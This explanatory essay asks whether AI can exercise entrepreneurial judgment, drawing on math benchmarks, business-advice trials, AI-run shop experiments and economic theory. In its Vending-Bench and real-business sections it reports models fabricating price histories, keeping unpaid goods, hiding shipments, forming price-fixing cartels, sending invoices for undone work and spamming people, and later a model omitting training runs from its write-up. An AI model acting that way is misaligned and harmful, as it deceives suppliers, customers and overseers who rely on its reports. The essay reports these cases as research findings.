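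Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and did not let them use AI to help design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used its experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

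A model can be this good at choosing experiments and still miss a new method. Suppose there are ten known ways to change a training procedure, each test takes 100 hours of computing, and the best of the ten raises the score by 2 points. An expert who finds it on the seventh test uses 700 hours. A model that finds it on the third uses 300, so it is 2.3 times as efficient. If an unlisted eleventh method would raise the score by 10 points, neither the expert nor the model will find it by choosing well among the ten, because somebody has to add it to the list first.

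Good experiments can help with that, because a strange result may suggest a new method. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues didn't use their failures this way. David Africa, another of the original authors, observed that one agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in that study and in Epoch's first trial, so it might do better on their tasks too.

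### First Proof

Mathematicians run a similar test called First Proof, using problems they have solved but not published. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten questions in *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted while people tried to solve the problems with AI. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. The first round produced no official scores because the organizers did not grade the attempts or check how much people had helped the AI.

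*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which the organizers ran themselves. Before choosing the problems, they had contributors test candidates on existing models through a service that kept no record of the questions. None of those models solved any of the final ten. The organizers dropped two other problems because the models' answers showed that these followed quickly from published results.

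Each system then had 24 hours and no human help. At least two expert referees graded each answer without knowing which system had written it. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third round in October.

| System | Passed in June | Correct in October |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| OpenAI's model alone (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, then GPT-6 Astra) | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
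| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 of 10 | Not tested |
| Princeton Momus | 1 of 10 | Not tested |
| Humanize (open-weight model Kimi K3) | Not tested | 0 of 10 |

ProofCouncil is a program that makes many calls to OpenAI's models and a few others. In June, errors on OpenAI's servers kept it from answering one problem. The organizers think it would probably have solved that problem, raising its score to 7. Its October run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the October round also included Anthropic's Siege and a system called MerLean. Each of the ten October problems was solved by at least one system, up from seven problems in June.

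*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds because the problems and the scoring changed. The October problems had human proofs of up to 12 pages instead of 8, and wrong answers could lose points. With only ten problems in each round, chance could also explain a rise from 5 to 7.

A passing grade doesn't show that a system found the withheld idea. The June reports are detailed enough to compare the answers with the human proofs, and the clearest match is on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy, who contributed the problem, considered their argument rather novel and had spent four to five months on the larger conjecture behind it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced a complete proof with the same general strategy, though one referee said the proof had "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

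Another problem was unpublished, but its main idea had already appeared in print. Richard Schwartz had worked on and off for about four years to prove that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide, and a journal published his proof in 2025. For First Proof, he posed a version that used flat triangles instead of smooth paper. Three systems solved it by adapting his published proof, and ProofCouncil reused his labels without citing him. Adapting the proof took some skill, but the systems did not have to invent the argument.

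ProofCouncil also passed one problem without finding the withheld idea. In this problem, several coins have a total weight of 1, and each lands heads with probability *p*. The task is to find the values of *p* for which there is at least a probability *p* that the coins landing heads weigh at least *p* in total. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov's main idea was to link the problem to an almost 40-year-old conjecture, which let them prove the inequality for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed the link but proved the inequality for a different family of values, *p* = 2/*k* for whole numbers *k* of at least 6. The referees judged this result novel. On another problem, about equations with random noise, ProofCouncil found a correct proof that differed from the human one.

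No system's answer to a geometry problem by Larry Guth passed. A referee wrote that ProofCouncil's partial answer had "some of the ideas in the author's solution, but not the most novel idea". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a nonexistent theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove.

One problem used a geometric object that Sucharit Sarkar and two colleagues had just defined. Sarkar thought the main challenge was understanding the definition. All four systems understood it well enough to construct a counterexample, so a model can work with a new concept if a person supplies it. Abouzaid and colleagues say they don't yet know how to test whether AI can produce useful definitions or interesting conjectures of its own.

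A set of problems is a clean test only until its solutions are public. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) later reported that a system called Ansatz passed all ten of the June problems with web search switched off. But if the underlying model was trained on text from after June, that text could have included the solutions.

### Models trained only on old text

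A more ambitious proposal is to train a model only on text from before 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The model would need a new concept, because the theory explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Researchers could check its answer against Mercury's orbit. Astronomers already knew that the orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference.

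Nobody seems to have published an attempt at this test, but several groups have built models with suitable cutoffs. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a 774-million-parameter model trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. It imitates the style of the period well but is often incoherent. For example, a passage it generated about photography says that "the exposure must not exceed one second at least".

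Newer models are larger. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Its survey of the field lists Ranke-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and versions with training cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese with an earlier cutoff.

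A misdated scan or a modern editor's preface can expose such a model to later knowledge. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks TypewriterLM and similar models for these leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. One check measures how improbable a description of each event is under the model, in bits per byte. If a model gives a 100-byte sentence a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, the score is 1.2. Scores should be higher for events after the cutoff, because the model's training text should not cover them. In the other check, the model answers questions about the events, and a correct answer about a later event may be a sign of a leak.

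The scores started to rise around each model's cutoff date and were higher afterward. The paper concludes that the models generally respect their cutoffs but that the test cannot rule out leaks. For the relativity test, it would be especially weak evidence that nothing had leaked, because a single preface explaining Einstein's theory could spoil the relativity test without noticeably changing an average over thousands of events.

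A failure would also be hard to interpret. Felin and Holweg estimate that an early 2024 language model learned from about 240 times as much text as TypewriterLM. Today's best models also get much of their reasoning ability from later training on problems with checked answers. Researchers could give an old-text model similar training, but they would have to keep modern physics out of the problems and any worked examples.

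They would also have to decide what to ask the model. Special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, could be in the training text, but it does not cover gravity. If they asked the model to make gravity consistent with special relativity, they would be giving it a question whose importance Einstein had to recognize on his own.

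## How well does AI do when it advises or runs a business?

AI advice has helped some business owners and hurt others, and AI systems that run real businesses on their own usually lose money. Most of their failures so far have come from ordinary weaknesses, such as believing a customer's false claim, rather than from radical novelty.

### The same advice, different results

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) measured how AI advice affected revenue and profit in a randomized trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They describe the trial in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* and in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The owners worked in trades such as food, agriculture and car washing, and 80 percent had never used generative AI before. From May to November 2023, half of the owners could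 ask a GPT-4 adviser for help over WhatsApp.

The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. The adviser made results nearly 10 percent worse for owners whose businesses had been doing poorly before the trial, and may have improved them by over 15 percent for those who had been doing well. If the two groups were the same size, the average effect would be a gain of 2.5 percent, which is small compared with the differences between one small business and another. A simple comparison of 320 owners with 320 others has a standard error of about 0.08 standard deviations (the square root of 2/320), so it could easily miss an average effect smaller than about 0.16 standard deviations.

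Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the difference seems to have come from which suggestions they put into practice. However, the researchers randomly assigned the adviser but not earlier success, and stronger owners may also have had more cash to act on good suggestions. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim expect training text to contain what a strategist needs. It probably does for a car wash, but the owner still has to judge which general advice suits their location. The trial used GPT-4, which is far weaker than the models of 2026, so a repeat could turn out differently.

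### Judging plans against experts

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim compared language models with entrepreneurs and investors, using material from a startup accelerator and a startup competition. They concluded that the models of the time could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as those people. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, had AI models and human experts rank business models. Single AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many of them tended to resemble the experts'. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* summarizes such studies as finding that performance depends on the setting, how the evaluation is organized, and how people and machines divide the work.

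Combining evaluations helps because random errors partly cancel out, although errors that all the evaluations share do not. If a model picks the better of two plans 60 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, the majority verdict of 25 evaluations is right about 85 percent of the time.

Agreement with experts is also a weak test of a model's advice about a new kind of product, because the experts may be wrong. A model that agreed with IBM's consultants would have rejected Haloid's 914 copier.

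### Plenty of ideas, few opportunities

If the Kenyan owners' results depended on choosing well among suggestions, they fit Ramoglou, Chandra and Jin's view that judgment is the scarce skill once AI makes business ideas plentiful. In the Journal of Management Studies, they point out that a founder who pursues a false opportunity loses money, time and the chance to pursue a more realistic venture.

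In their method, people take the lead in eliminating bad ideas, so they see entrepreneurs as restraining machine creativity. They suggest that governments spend less on programs that teach founders to be creative and more on programs that improve their judgment. They report no trial of the method but say researchers could test it with live experiments.

### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let a version of Claude called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet was told to make a profit and could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers and set prices. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that this version lost money over time. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

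The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The shop largely stopped having weeks with a loss, even as it expanded to New York and London. Anthropic considers the new procedures one of the most effective changes. Claudius had to research costs and delivery times before it quoted a price, which made its prices higher and its promises more realistic. Its inventory system always showed what it had paid for each item, and Claudius could collect payment before ordering. A second agent, Clothius, took over custom goods such as T-shirts and made a decent profit on many of them.

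An AI chief executive called Seymour Cash helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It rejected over a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. The two agents ran on the same model, so they shared many blind spots. Some nights they began exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

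They also remained easy to fool. An employee asked Claudius to lock in a price for onions in January, and Seymour Cash drafted a contract for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. If onions had cost 90 cents in January, the shop would have owed the employee $100. Neither agent realized that a 1958 US law bans onion futures until another employee told them. In a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, Claudius accepted an employee's unsupported claim to speak for a department, then announced that a staff member had become the actual chief executive.

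Reporters at the Wall Street Journal tested the AI-run shop in their newsroom and found ways to get free goods. According to Futurism, the AI started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, and that this led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

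### A simulated year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a year of running a vending machine business. An agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee for the machine, looks for suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and reliable ones can go out of business. The table combines the leaderboard with newer results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

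| Model | Average balance after one year | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's balance. This is a calculated figure, so it doesn't show how well real people would do.

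The best models use their tools steadily throughout the year and find suppliers with good prices. The simulation therefore rewards persistence and bargaining more than originality. Sales depend on factors such as season, weather and price, so an agent can't create a kind of demand the designers left out.

The models were also sometimes dishonest in business. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 made up price histories when bargaining with suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. In a simulated contest between vending machines, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in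 simulated vending competition* (2026).

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of business simulations other than Vending-Bench. On Vending-Bench, it planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer who would depend on it for supplies. Andon Labs had set the task up as retail, so the plan went beyond the assigned business. The plan is at most a new combination on the four levels of novelty, since wholesaling and controlling a rival's supplies are both old practices. Fable 5's written reasoning also shows that it knew the customers were simulated, so it may behave differently with real ones.

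### Fifteen businesses and twelve sales

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models had to come up with their own businesses and sell to real customers, rather than run a vending machine, which comes with a location and a familiar type of product. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each model launched five businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 for each, and ran them for 77 hours without human help. The models could advertise but not send unsolicited messages. They had to deliver within 24 hours and sell something a customer couldn't get by simply asking a chatbot.

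| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

Astra sold nothing but came first because it lost the least money. The Chinese news report *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (新智元, 2026) cites Andon Labs as saying that Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, more out of pessimism than from data. A model that spent nothing would have beaten all three. Claude's 11 sales are better evidence of an ability to find demand than Astra's first place is.

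Astra also played the restraining role that Ramoglou, Chandra and Jin assign to people, and none of the 15 businesses succeeded, so its caution was never shown to be wrong. But someone who rejects every idea avoids every loss and also turns down the 914. The test therefore can't show that Astra has good judgment, which would require it to back successes as well as reject failures.

Seventy-seven hours is very little time for a new business. Haloid's sharp growth with the 914 took seven years. Andon Labs gives no results for people under the same rules, but human founders would also rarely make a profit in three days. Judging by their names, such as Translated by Tomorrow and Same Day Funeral Programs, the businesses also seem to offer familiar services rather than try to create a new market.

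Shorter trials by the company Bottleneck Labs went no better. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* gave an agent a working iPhone app, $350 and 24 hours to grow the business. The agent made several useful changes to the app's code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned nothing. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) then gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned any revenue, and almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,431 of work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them.

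Longer experiments with physical premises have had mixed results. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (May 2026) described a busy Stockholm café run by an agent named Mona. People may visit an AI-run café out of curiosity, so early sales don't show that it can keep its customers. Another agent, Luna, received $100,000 and a three-year lease for a shop in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna hired employees but made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) says that by September the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

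### Which failures came from novelty?

| Failure | Likely main cause |
|---|---|
| Selling tungsten cubes at a loss | Pressure from customers, and no constant view of what the items had cost |
| Giving goods away in the newsroom | Manipulation |
| Announcing the wrong chief executive | Manipulation |
| Drafting an illegal onion contract | Failure to check an existing law |
| Chatting all night about transcendence | Loss of focus during a long run |
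| Sending invoices for work not done | Misconduct in pursuit of revenue |
| Finding few or no customers for a new business | Uncertain demand, little time and limited ways to reach people |

The first six failures are weak evidence about radical novelty, because human shopkeepers have dealt with haggling, theft and false claims for centuries. Poor memory probably contributed to Claudius's early losses, since its new tools included customer records and reminders. The evidence for poor arithmetic is weaker. Claudius sold items below cost, but the inventory system had not always shown it the cost. Its prices improved once the system consistently showed costs and Claudius had to research each product first.

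The last failure is the closest to Knightian uncertainty, because nobody could calculate in advance how many people would buy from a new website. But the possible outcomes were obvious, including that a business might attract no customers. The trials provide almost no evidence about whether AI can create a market that nobody has imagined, since none of the ventures seems to have been an attempt to do so.

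### When every firm follows an AI

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* presents a mathematical model of a market in which each firm's AI chooses its strategy. Each AI has a catalog of possibly billions of business models and a set of theories about what each would earn. In every period, the AI picks the business model with the best forecast, observes only that one's result, and updates its forecasts.

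The paper proves that the forecasts eventually become almost perfect for the business models that the firms keep using, but forecasts for untried models can stay wrong forever. In the paper's example, two firms each choose an output of 22.5, 30 or 45 units. The price is 100 minus the total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. At first, both AIs forecast a profit of 837 from making 22.5 units, 778 from 30 and 534 from 45, so both firms make 22.5 units and the price is 55.

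Random noise sometimes changes the price they observe, so their forecast for 22.5 units settles near 959. Their forecasts for 30 and 45 units remain at 778 and 534 because neither firm tries those outputs. But if one firm switched to 30 units while the other kept producing 22.5, it could expect about 1,080. The two AIs have made no agreement, yet customers pay 55 instead of the 40 they would pay if both firms produced 30 units.

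The two firms in this example end up with the same strategy, as Felin and Holweg would expect, but the proof also allows firms to settle into different profitable positions. The general result is that firms stop trying new business models, often long before they have tried everything in the catalog. Their products may keep changing, because a business model can include research and regular product launches.

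The proof assumes that the link between strategies and results never changes, so it doesn't cover a shift in the market, but the example can still show why one would cause trouble. Suppose an AI has averaged a profit of 959 over 1,000 periods, and a rival's invention then permanently cuts it to 400. If the AI weights all its results equally, its forecast will take about 480 more periods to fall below the 778 it expects from 30 units. Giving recent results more weight would speed this up. But the AI wouldn't notice if an untried business model became more profitable, because it would have no results for that model. A firm could reduce this problem by occasionally trying an option that looks worse.

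The catalog can already contain combinations that nobody has tried. A retailer's AI with a low-price chain and a high-quality chain in its catalog might combine them into one that offers good quality at a fairly low price. But if the managers discover that customers disagree about what counts as quality, they have to add that distinction before the AI can design shops for each group. Under the four levels of novelty, the combined chain is a new combination, while the distinction the managers add is closer to a new concept.

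The paper assumes that people can sense when the catalog is incomplete and that current AI systems cannot. It calls this its most controversial assumption and leaves open whether the human advantage will last. Because the proof relies on this assumption, it isn't evidence that machines can't expand the catalog themselves. A language model with access to the firm's software could write a new entry if its owner allowed it.

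Even a manager who could expand the catalog might choose not to. In the paper's model, searching for a cheaper way to run the business pays only if

*p* × δᵈ × (2ω − 1) × *s*/(1 − δ) > *K* + φ + *p* × (1 − δᵈ) × *V*

*p* is the chance that the search succeeds, *s* is the yearly saving, and *d* is the number of years before the market settles again. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar received next year, and ω is the chance that the firm keeps the saving instead of setting off fierce competition. On the right, *K* is the cost of the search, φ is the expected cost of disruption, and *V* is the value of the business as it is.

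Suppose *p* is 0.5, δ is 0.9, *d* is 2, ω is 0.8 and the saving is $10,000 a year. The left side is then 0.5 × 0.81 × 0.6 × $100,000, or $24,300. If the search and the disruption cost $5,000 each and the business is worth $100,000, the right side is $19,500, so the search is worthwhile. If the AI has made the business worth $200,000, the right side rises to $29,000, and the manager is better off leaving the AI's strategy alone.

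## Can a machine hold final judgment, or only judgment delegated to it?

Klein, an economist at Baylor University, argues that AI can only exercise judgment that people delegate to it. Even a manager who leaves an AI's strategy alone has decided to do so. If final judgment belongs to whoever owns the business, Klein is right for as long as only people can own one. But that argument depends on who can own property, so it doesn't show a limit on what AI can do.

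### Why judgment comes with ownership

Klein developed the theory behind this argument with Nicolai Foss and others. The theory defines an entrepreneur as someone who owns resources, decides how to use them under Knightian uncertainty, and bears the loss if the decision is wrong. Suppose an owner opens a shop and pays a manager $60,000 a year. The owner keeps any profit left after all costs and bears any loss, while the manager gets $60,000 either way.

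Foss, Klein and Bylund (2011), in *Entrepreneurship and the Economics of the Firm*, explain why someone with good judgment can't just sell it. When nobody agrees on a venture's chances, nobody can work out what one person's opinion of it is worth, so no employer can set a fair wage for it. The person has to start a firm and back the opinion with assets. Until then, business decisions are "mere parlor games", a phrase they quote from the economist Murray Rothbard.

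The owner of an asset also gets the income from uses that nobody foresaw. Haloid leased its copiers to firms and charged them for copies above a monthly allowance, so it earned more as offices found new things to copy.

In *Original and Derived Judgment*, Foss, Foss and Klein (2006) call the owner's judgment original and the judgment of employees who make decisions on the owner's behalf derived. Their theory covers any business decision under uncertainty, whether or not it takes imagination, so original judgment need not be inventive. For example, a laundromat owner who changes nothing for thirty years still exercises original judgment by keeping the business open.

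### Klein's coin toss

Klein applies the theory to AI in his post for the Mises Institute. An owner can give an agent wide authority, but the agent, human or artificial, can't change the limits of that authority. Klein writes, "The choice to let someone else make a decision is still a choice." He illustrates this with Anton Chigurh, the killer in Cormac McCarthy's *No Country for Old Men*, who tosses a coin to decide whether someone will die. Chigurh acts as if the coin made the decision, but one of his victims refuses to call the toss and tells him that the choice is his.

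This settles who is responsible, but not how good the delegate is. An owner who delegates ten yes-or-no decisions to a coin toss can expect to get five right. An owner who delegates them to a good adviser might get eight right, because the adviser knows something about the decisions.

Klein also argues that because language models operate only under risk, they can hold derived but not original judgment. This doesn't follow, since he describes derived judgment as making decisions under uncertainty too, so a machine that could handle only risk couldn't hold derived judgment either. And if original judgment belongs to owners by definition, how a machine works has no bearing on whether it can hold original judgment.

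In his article for Baylor University, Klein defines original judgment differently, as setting goals, defining priorities and accepting responsibility for outcomes. He says AI cannot choose the goals it works toward. That is largely a claim about ability, and it needs separate evidence because a person can own a business or set its priorities without doing both.

### An inventor, an AI agent and an AI owner

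Two employees of the manufacturing company 3M invented the sticky note. Spencer Silver, a chemist, made an unusually weak glue, and his colleague Art Fry used it on bookmarks. *Without Judgement* (Dew, 2011) describes what followed. The product failed when 3M launched it in 1977 because consumers hadn't tried it. A year later, 3M flooded Boise, Idaho, with samples, and 90 percent of the people who tried them said they would buy the notes.

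By the ownership definition, Silver and Fry exercised only derived judgment, because 3M's owners bore the cost of failure. The reasoning comes from Knight, who wrote in 1921 that control of a business consists mainly of choosing someone else to do the controlling, and that this choice is the responsible decision. A foreman judges workers, a superintendent judges foremen, and even a president with full discretion is doing a job that others assigned.

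Derived judgment can therefore include inventing a product. Foss and Klein (2012), in *Internal organization*, acknowledge that employees often play a key role in developing business opportunities. If AI can hold only derived judgment, it is in the same position as Silver, Fry and almost every other salaried scientist, and that limit alone does not prevent it from reaching any of the four levels of novelty.

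An AI agent with a budget and a broad mandate, such as Luna in its San Francisco shop, is in much the same position. Its owner may review almost none of its decisions but can still shut it down. Unlike a human manager, the agent doesn't own its labor, so it can't resign or take part of its pay as a share of the profit. Knight thought anyone whose pay depends on results bears some of the uncertainty and has some control, so a manager with a bonus can hold a little original judgment, but the agent has none.

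Owners can also test an AI agent in a way they can't test a person. Knight thought owners choose managers largely by intuition, because nobody can calculate how good someone's judgment will be. But an owner could run 100 copies of an agent through a simulated year. If 20 go bankrupt, the estimated failure rate is 20 percent, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Choosing the agent then becomes partly a matter of measurable risk, at least for conditions like those in the simulation.

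An owner who delegates work to an AI still has to check that work, whether or not the model has interests of its own. Davidson (2024) argues in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* that machines are not opportunistic, so he expects delegation to AI to avoid a common problem with human agents, who may deceive the owner to serve their own interests. That is doubtful in practice. In Epoch AI's test, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol left its repeated training runs out of its write-up.

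Suppose a country let AI systems own property, and one of them opened a shop with its own money. It would bear the losses, and if it also owned its parameters and computers, nobody else could switch it off or withdraw its authority. By the ownership definition, it would then hold original judgment, but its abilities would be the same as before the law changed.

Knight's account of people has the same implication. He wrote that someone who does not own their own powers is a slave and "outside the system altogether". The law denied enslaved people original judgment in this sense, but that denial was no evidence of whether they could run a business.

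### A claim that no performance can refute

As long as only people can own businesses, no performance by a machine could refute the ownership claim. Even if an AI founded a hundred profitable firms in markets nobody had imagined, its judgment would still be derived. The claim is useful for deciding who must answer for a decision, because the answer doesn't change with each new model. But we can't use it to predict what AI will be able to do, because it is compatible with any performance.

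*Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* replies to this kind of immunity, contending that the denial of machine judgment is, by any falsifiable standard, "in the process of being falsified". Its title refers to "God of the gaps", a criticism of people who credit God with whatever science hasn't yet explained, which leaves God less to do after each discovery. Economists could similarly define judgment as whatever machines can't do yet.

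The demand for a testable claim is reasonable. *From Knightian uncertainty to real‐structuredness* (Rapp, 2022) calls the notion of judgment "virtually a black box", because theorists have explained what judgment does more than what it is. But "any falsifiable standard" goes too far. AI now forecasts single events about as well as skilled people and has produced valuable new combinations, but it has not yet created a new kind of market. If that is the standard, the evidence so far doesn't falsify the denial that machines can hold final judgment.

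The paper also treats entrepreneurial judgment as closely related to the theory of search that the economist George Stigler published in 1961. Stigler's buyer keeps collecting price quotes until another quote would cost more than it is likely to save. Suppose prices are spread evenly between $100 and $200. The lowest of *n* quotes then averages 100 + 100/(*n* + 1) dollars. The fifth quote saves $3.33 on average and the sixth saves $2.38, so a buyer who spends $3 worth of time on each quote should stop at five, for an average price of about $117. If a machine can get quotes for 10 cents each, it should collect 31, for an average price of about $103.

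If judgment is a search of this kind, cheap computing should make machines good at it. The paper adds that the architecture of language models resembles constrained maximization, or finding the best result within fixed limits. But Stigler's buyer already knows what to buy and how prices vary, so his search is a problem of risk. Davidson quotes Israel Kirzner, an Austrian-school economist, who describes an entrepreneur's discovery as finding "something hitherto unsuspected". Nobody can work out in advance how many price quotes it would take to find that. Programs can also search without a fixed target, as the novelty search in mazes did, but Stigler's rule doesn't determine when such a search should stop.

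### Can something without needs choose an end?

The best argument that machines lack an ability, and not just property, comes from biology. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, starts from the fact that a living cell makes its own parts, including the proteins and membranes that keep it alive and let it make more. Its basic goal is to keep existing, and nobody gave it that goal. Even a bacterium swimming toward food acts on its own behalf, although it has no thoughts or intentions. An algorithm gets its objective, data and computing environment from people, so Jaeger concludes that its goals always come from outside.

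Mises similarly held that people act to replace their present situation with one they expect to find more satisfactory. On this view, someone can choose an end only if some outcomes are better or worse *for them*. A shopkeeper may lose her home if she loses her savings, and she may close the shop if she decides the profit isn't worth the long hours. An AI told to make a profit can drop a product, but it has no needs that would give it a reason to prefer running a shop to not running one. This is the best argument for Klein's claim that an AI can never decide whether to be an entrepreneur.

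The Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (2026) applies a related idea to central planning. The economist Saifedean Ammous argues that however much information a computer has, it can't calculate profit and loss on capital that nobody owns or stands to lose.

The argument from needs is more convincing about choosing ends than about solving problems. OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis without needing anything from the result. Jaeger also claims that algorithms can't deal with ambiguous or ill-defined situations, which is harder to defend now. The three models that launched 15 businesses worked out what to sell and to whom, though they didn't make a profit. Having one's own goals also isn't enough for this kind of work, since bacteria have them and can't do it.

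Running a business may not require choosing ends. Knight wrote that a business has only one end, to make money, which is settled before anyone founds it. Every decision inside the business is about means, and only consumers choose ends. Mises, quoted in a Mises Wire article, said that the entrepreneur is driven solely by an interest in profit and succeeds only by serving consumers. If Knight and Mises are right, an AI whose owner tells it to make money has the same end as any other business. People would still choose what to buy and whether to start the business.

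The functional reply is that a system has a goal if it behaves as something with that goal would. Such a system keeps pursuing the goal despite obstacles, changes plans that fail, and gives up less important aims that conflict with the goal. In *Are Language Models Intelligent Enough for Entrepreneurial Work?*, Ramoglou, Shang and colleagues use ideas from Ludwig Wittgenstein and Alan Turing to challenge the view that language models are unreliable for tasks that require judgment because they don't think. An engineer could even give an AI something like a need by having its computers shut down when its money runs out.

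Jaeger could answer that this need also came from outside. People don't choose to feel hunger either, but on his account hunger belongs to a body that makes and maintains itself. If the two sides disagree only about whether an AI's goals are its own, a business trial can't settle the question, because they already agree about everything the AI does.

### Would people pass the same tests?

Many people would fail the tests that critics propose for machines. Under the ownership definition, a salaried chief executive who owns no shares doesn't hold original judgment. A shareholder who can't name any of the company's products might seem to hold it, although Knight avoided this result by treating most small shareholders as effectively lenders.

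People also tend to overlook genuine novelty. The economist Jason Potts puts this first in a list of ten features of human behavior that make it hard to choose new things under uncertainty, and Davidson cites it as a reason to doubt that a backward-looking AI could do better. But if judgment requires reliably spotting unprecedented opportunities, the consultants who saw no future for the Xerox 914 didn't have it either.

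Success alone isn't a fair test of judgment, because some people succeed by luck. If 1,024 founders each toss a coin to make five yes-or-no decisions, about 32 of them will get all five right. Anyone who looked only at those 32 would think they had excellent judgment. The success of the 914 copier therefore doesn't prove that Haloid's managers judged well, and one profitable year wouldn't prove that an AI did.

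*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) proposes a standard that could apply to both. It covers whether a decision was adequate given the evidence reasonably available, the objectives and constraints, and the main alternatives and their consequences. It also covers whether the decision maker could change course when the reasons changed. The paper recommends assessing these questions separately from the decision's outcome.

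Klein's own account gives a reason to apply such a standard to machines. He says managers improve their judgment by making decisions that matter and learning from the results, and he worries that automation will leave fewer people with that practice. If people can learn judgment from experience, researchers can test whether machines learn it too.

By this standard, a person and a machine can fail in the same way, by reaching a confident "no" without considering evidence that they had the time and means to get. IBM's consultants did so by relying mainly on mailroom managers when they could also have asked office workers. One AI agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues gave up with most of its time left and argued that no solution could exist.
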